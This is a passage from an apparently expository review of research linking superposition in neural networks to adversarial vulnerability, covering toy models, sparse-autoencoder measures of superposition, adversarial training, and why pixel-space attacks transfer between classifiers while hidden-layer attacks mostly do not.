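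Some of this pattern is built into the measure. The observed effects are approximately w_c · Δh, where Δh is the attack's effect on the narrow layer. In two dimensions, a change that moves the image from class s to class t can't point very far from w_t − w_s, so the two lists will usually agree. The result shows that the final layer's geometry shapes the effects of attacks, but not that it makes the network vulnerable.

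The last two columns suggest that reducing the overlap between class directions often doesn't prevent attacks. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the overlap by four-fifths, but the attack removed 85 per cent of the clean accuracy in the widest network, compared with 80 per cent in the narrowest. In the toy task, by contrast, attacks failed when every class had its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably use the low accuracy under attack to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, but the same result also means that vulnerability doesn't require overlap between class directions. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

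The figures of 5, 33 and 98 per cent all come from the toy task, and transfer between image classifiers was not measured. For images, the evidence is the high agreement between seeds, which shows that separately trained networks arrange the classes in similar ways. This makes transfer plausible, but it doesn't establish that the networks' input gradients align, because those gradients also depend on J(x) in the formula above.

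Stevinson and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100 per cent, and the order of the classes varied randomly between seeds. They think the usual order reflects which classes a network confuses, so it disappears when the network confuses almost none. These networks offer a way to test the theory. If the arrangement of classes in the final layer causes transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between them. If attacks still transfer well, the cause must lie in the earlier layers, which all started from the same pretrained weights.

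Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in many networks this may be something other than superposition.

### Robust training and the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, sparser features led to more superposition and generally to greater vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

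In real networks, Gorton and Lewis had to estimate superposition indirectly, from the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. This error should be higher when more features overlap. They found lower errors for ResNet-18s with more adversarial training on ImageNet, which suggests less superposition. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as clean images in the last stage of the network. This would be expected if attacks work by slightly changing many overlapping features, although unusual images might activate extra features for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that it causes vulnerability there.

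Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They take each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculate the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as four. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the four count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

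Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features, though it should always reduce it if superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way. Adversarial training as much as doubled the number on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. The rise in deep layers disappeared when the network was made a quarter as wide. They conclude that adversarial training adds features when the network has spare capacity and otherwise removes them.

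The two sets of results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10 is, so we would expect a reduction there under the pattern that Bereska and colleagues describe. Their measure also counts features without recording which ones overlap, so a network could store more features and still be more robust if the harmful overlaps were smaller. Similarly, robust models in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

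The amount of superposition in two networks doesn't determine whether adversarial examples transfer between them, because networks with equal amounts can arrange their features quite differently, as in the uncorrelated condition. To explain through superposition why robust models share more adversarial directions than ordinary ones, one would have to show that adversarial training makes their feature arrangements more alike, and neither of these measures compares arrangements between networks.

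### Attacks on pixels and attacks on hidden layers

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) works out a second consequence of the rotation argument. Suppose two networks compute the same function through different hidden activations, related by an invertible matrix. A perturbation of the input must affect both networks equally, but one added directly to the hidden activations generally will not, because the same vector represents something different in each network.

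If the matrix is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, the best hidden-layer attack on the first network is equally likely to help or harm the second. The ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H, or about 0.04 for the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer. So the two networks can share every adversarial direction in pixel space while sharing almost none in the coordinates of their hidden units.

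Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They optimised a single perturbation to make the networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of hidden layers succeeded on the attacked networks but mostly failed on new ones. The first hidden layer they tried was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

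The pixel result is weak evidence of gradient alignment because the perturbations were so large. The smallest limit was 0.25 per value, while the common limit of 8/255 is about 0.03. Even if Gupta and colleagues had first rescaled the pixels to unit variance, as is often done, their smallest limit would still be roughly twice the common one. The contrast between pixels and hidden layers is more informative because it shows that the hidden layers of these networks do not share a coordinate system.

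Hidden-layer attacks can transfer when the models' coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The average cosine between any two versions' hidden activations was above 0.9, and attacks on their internal word representations transferred consistently. Between language models from different developers, the cosine was below 0.05 and such attacks mostly failed. The 13 versions share a geometry because they started from the same model, as the geometric explanation proposes, whereas the shared geometry in the toy classification task comes from the data.

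These results suggest a more direct test of whether independently trained image classifiers share an arrangement. One could find the rotation that best maps one network's hidden activations on clean images onto another's, apply that rotation to a hidden-layer attack on the first network, and try the result on the second. If the two arrangements differ mainly by a rotation, the rotated attack should succeed far more often than the unrotated one.
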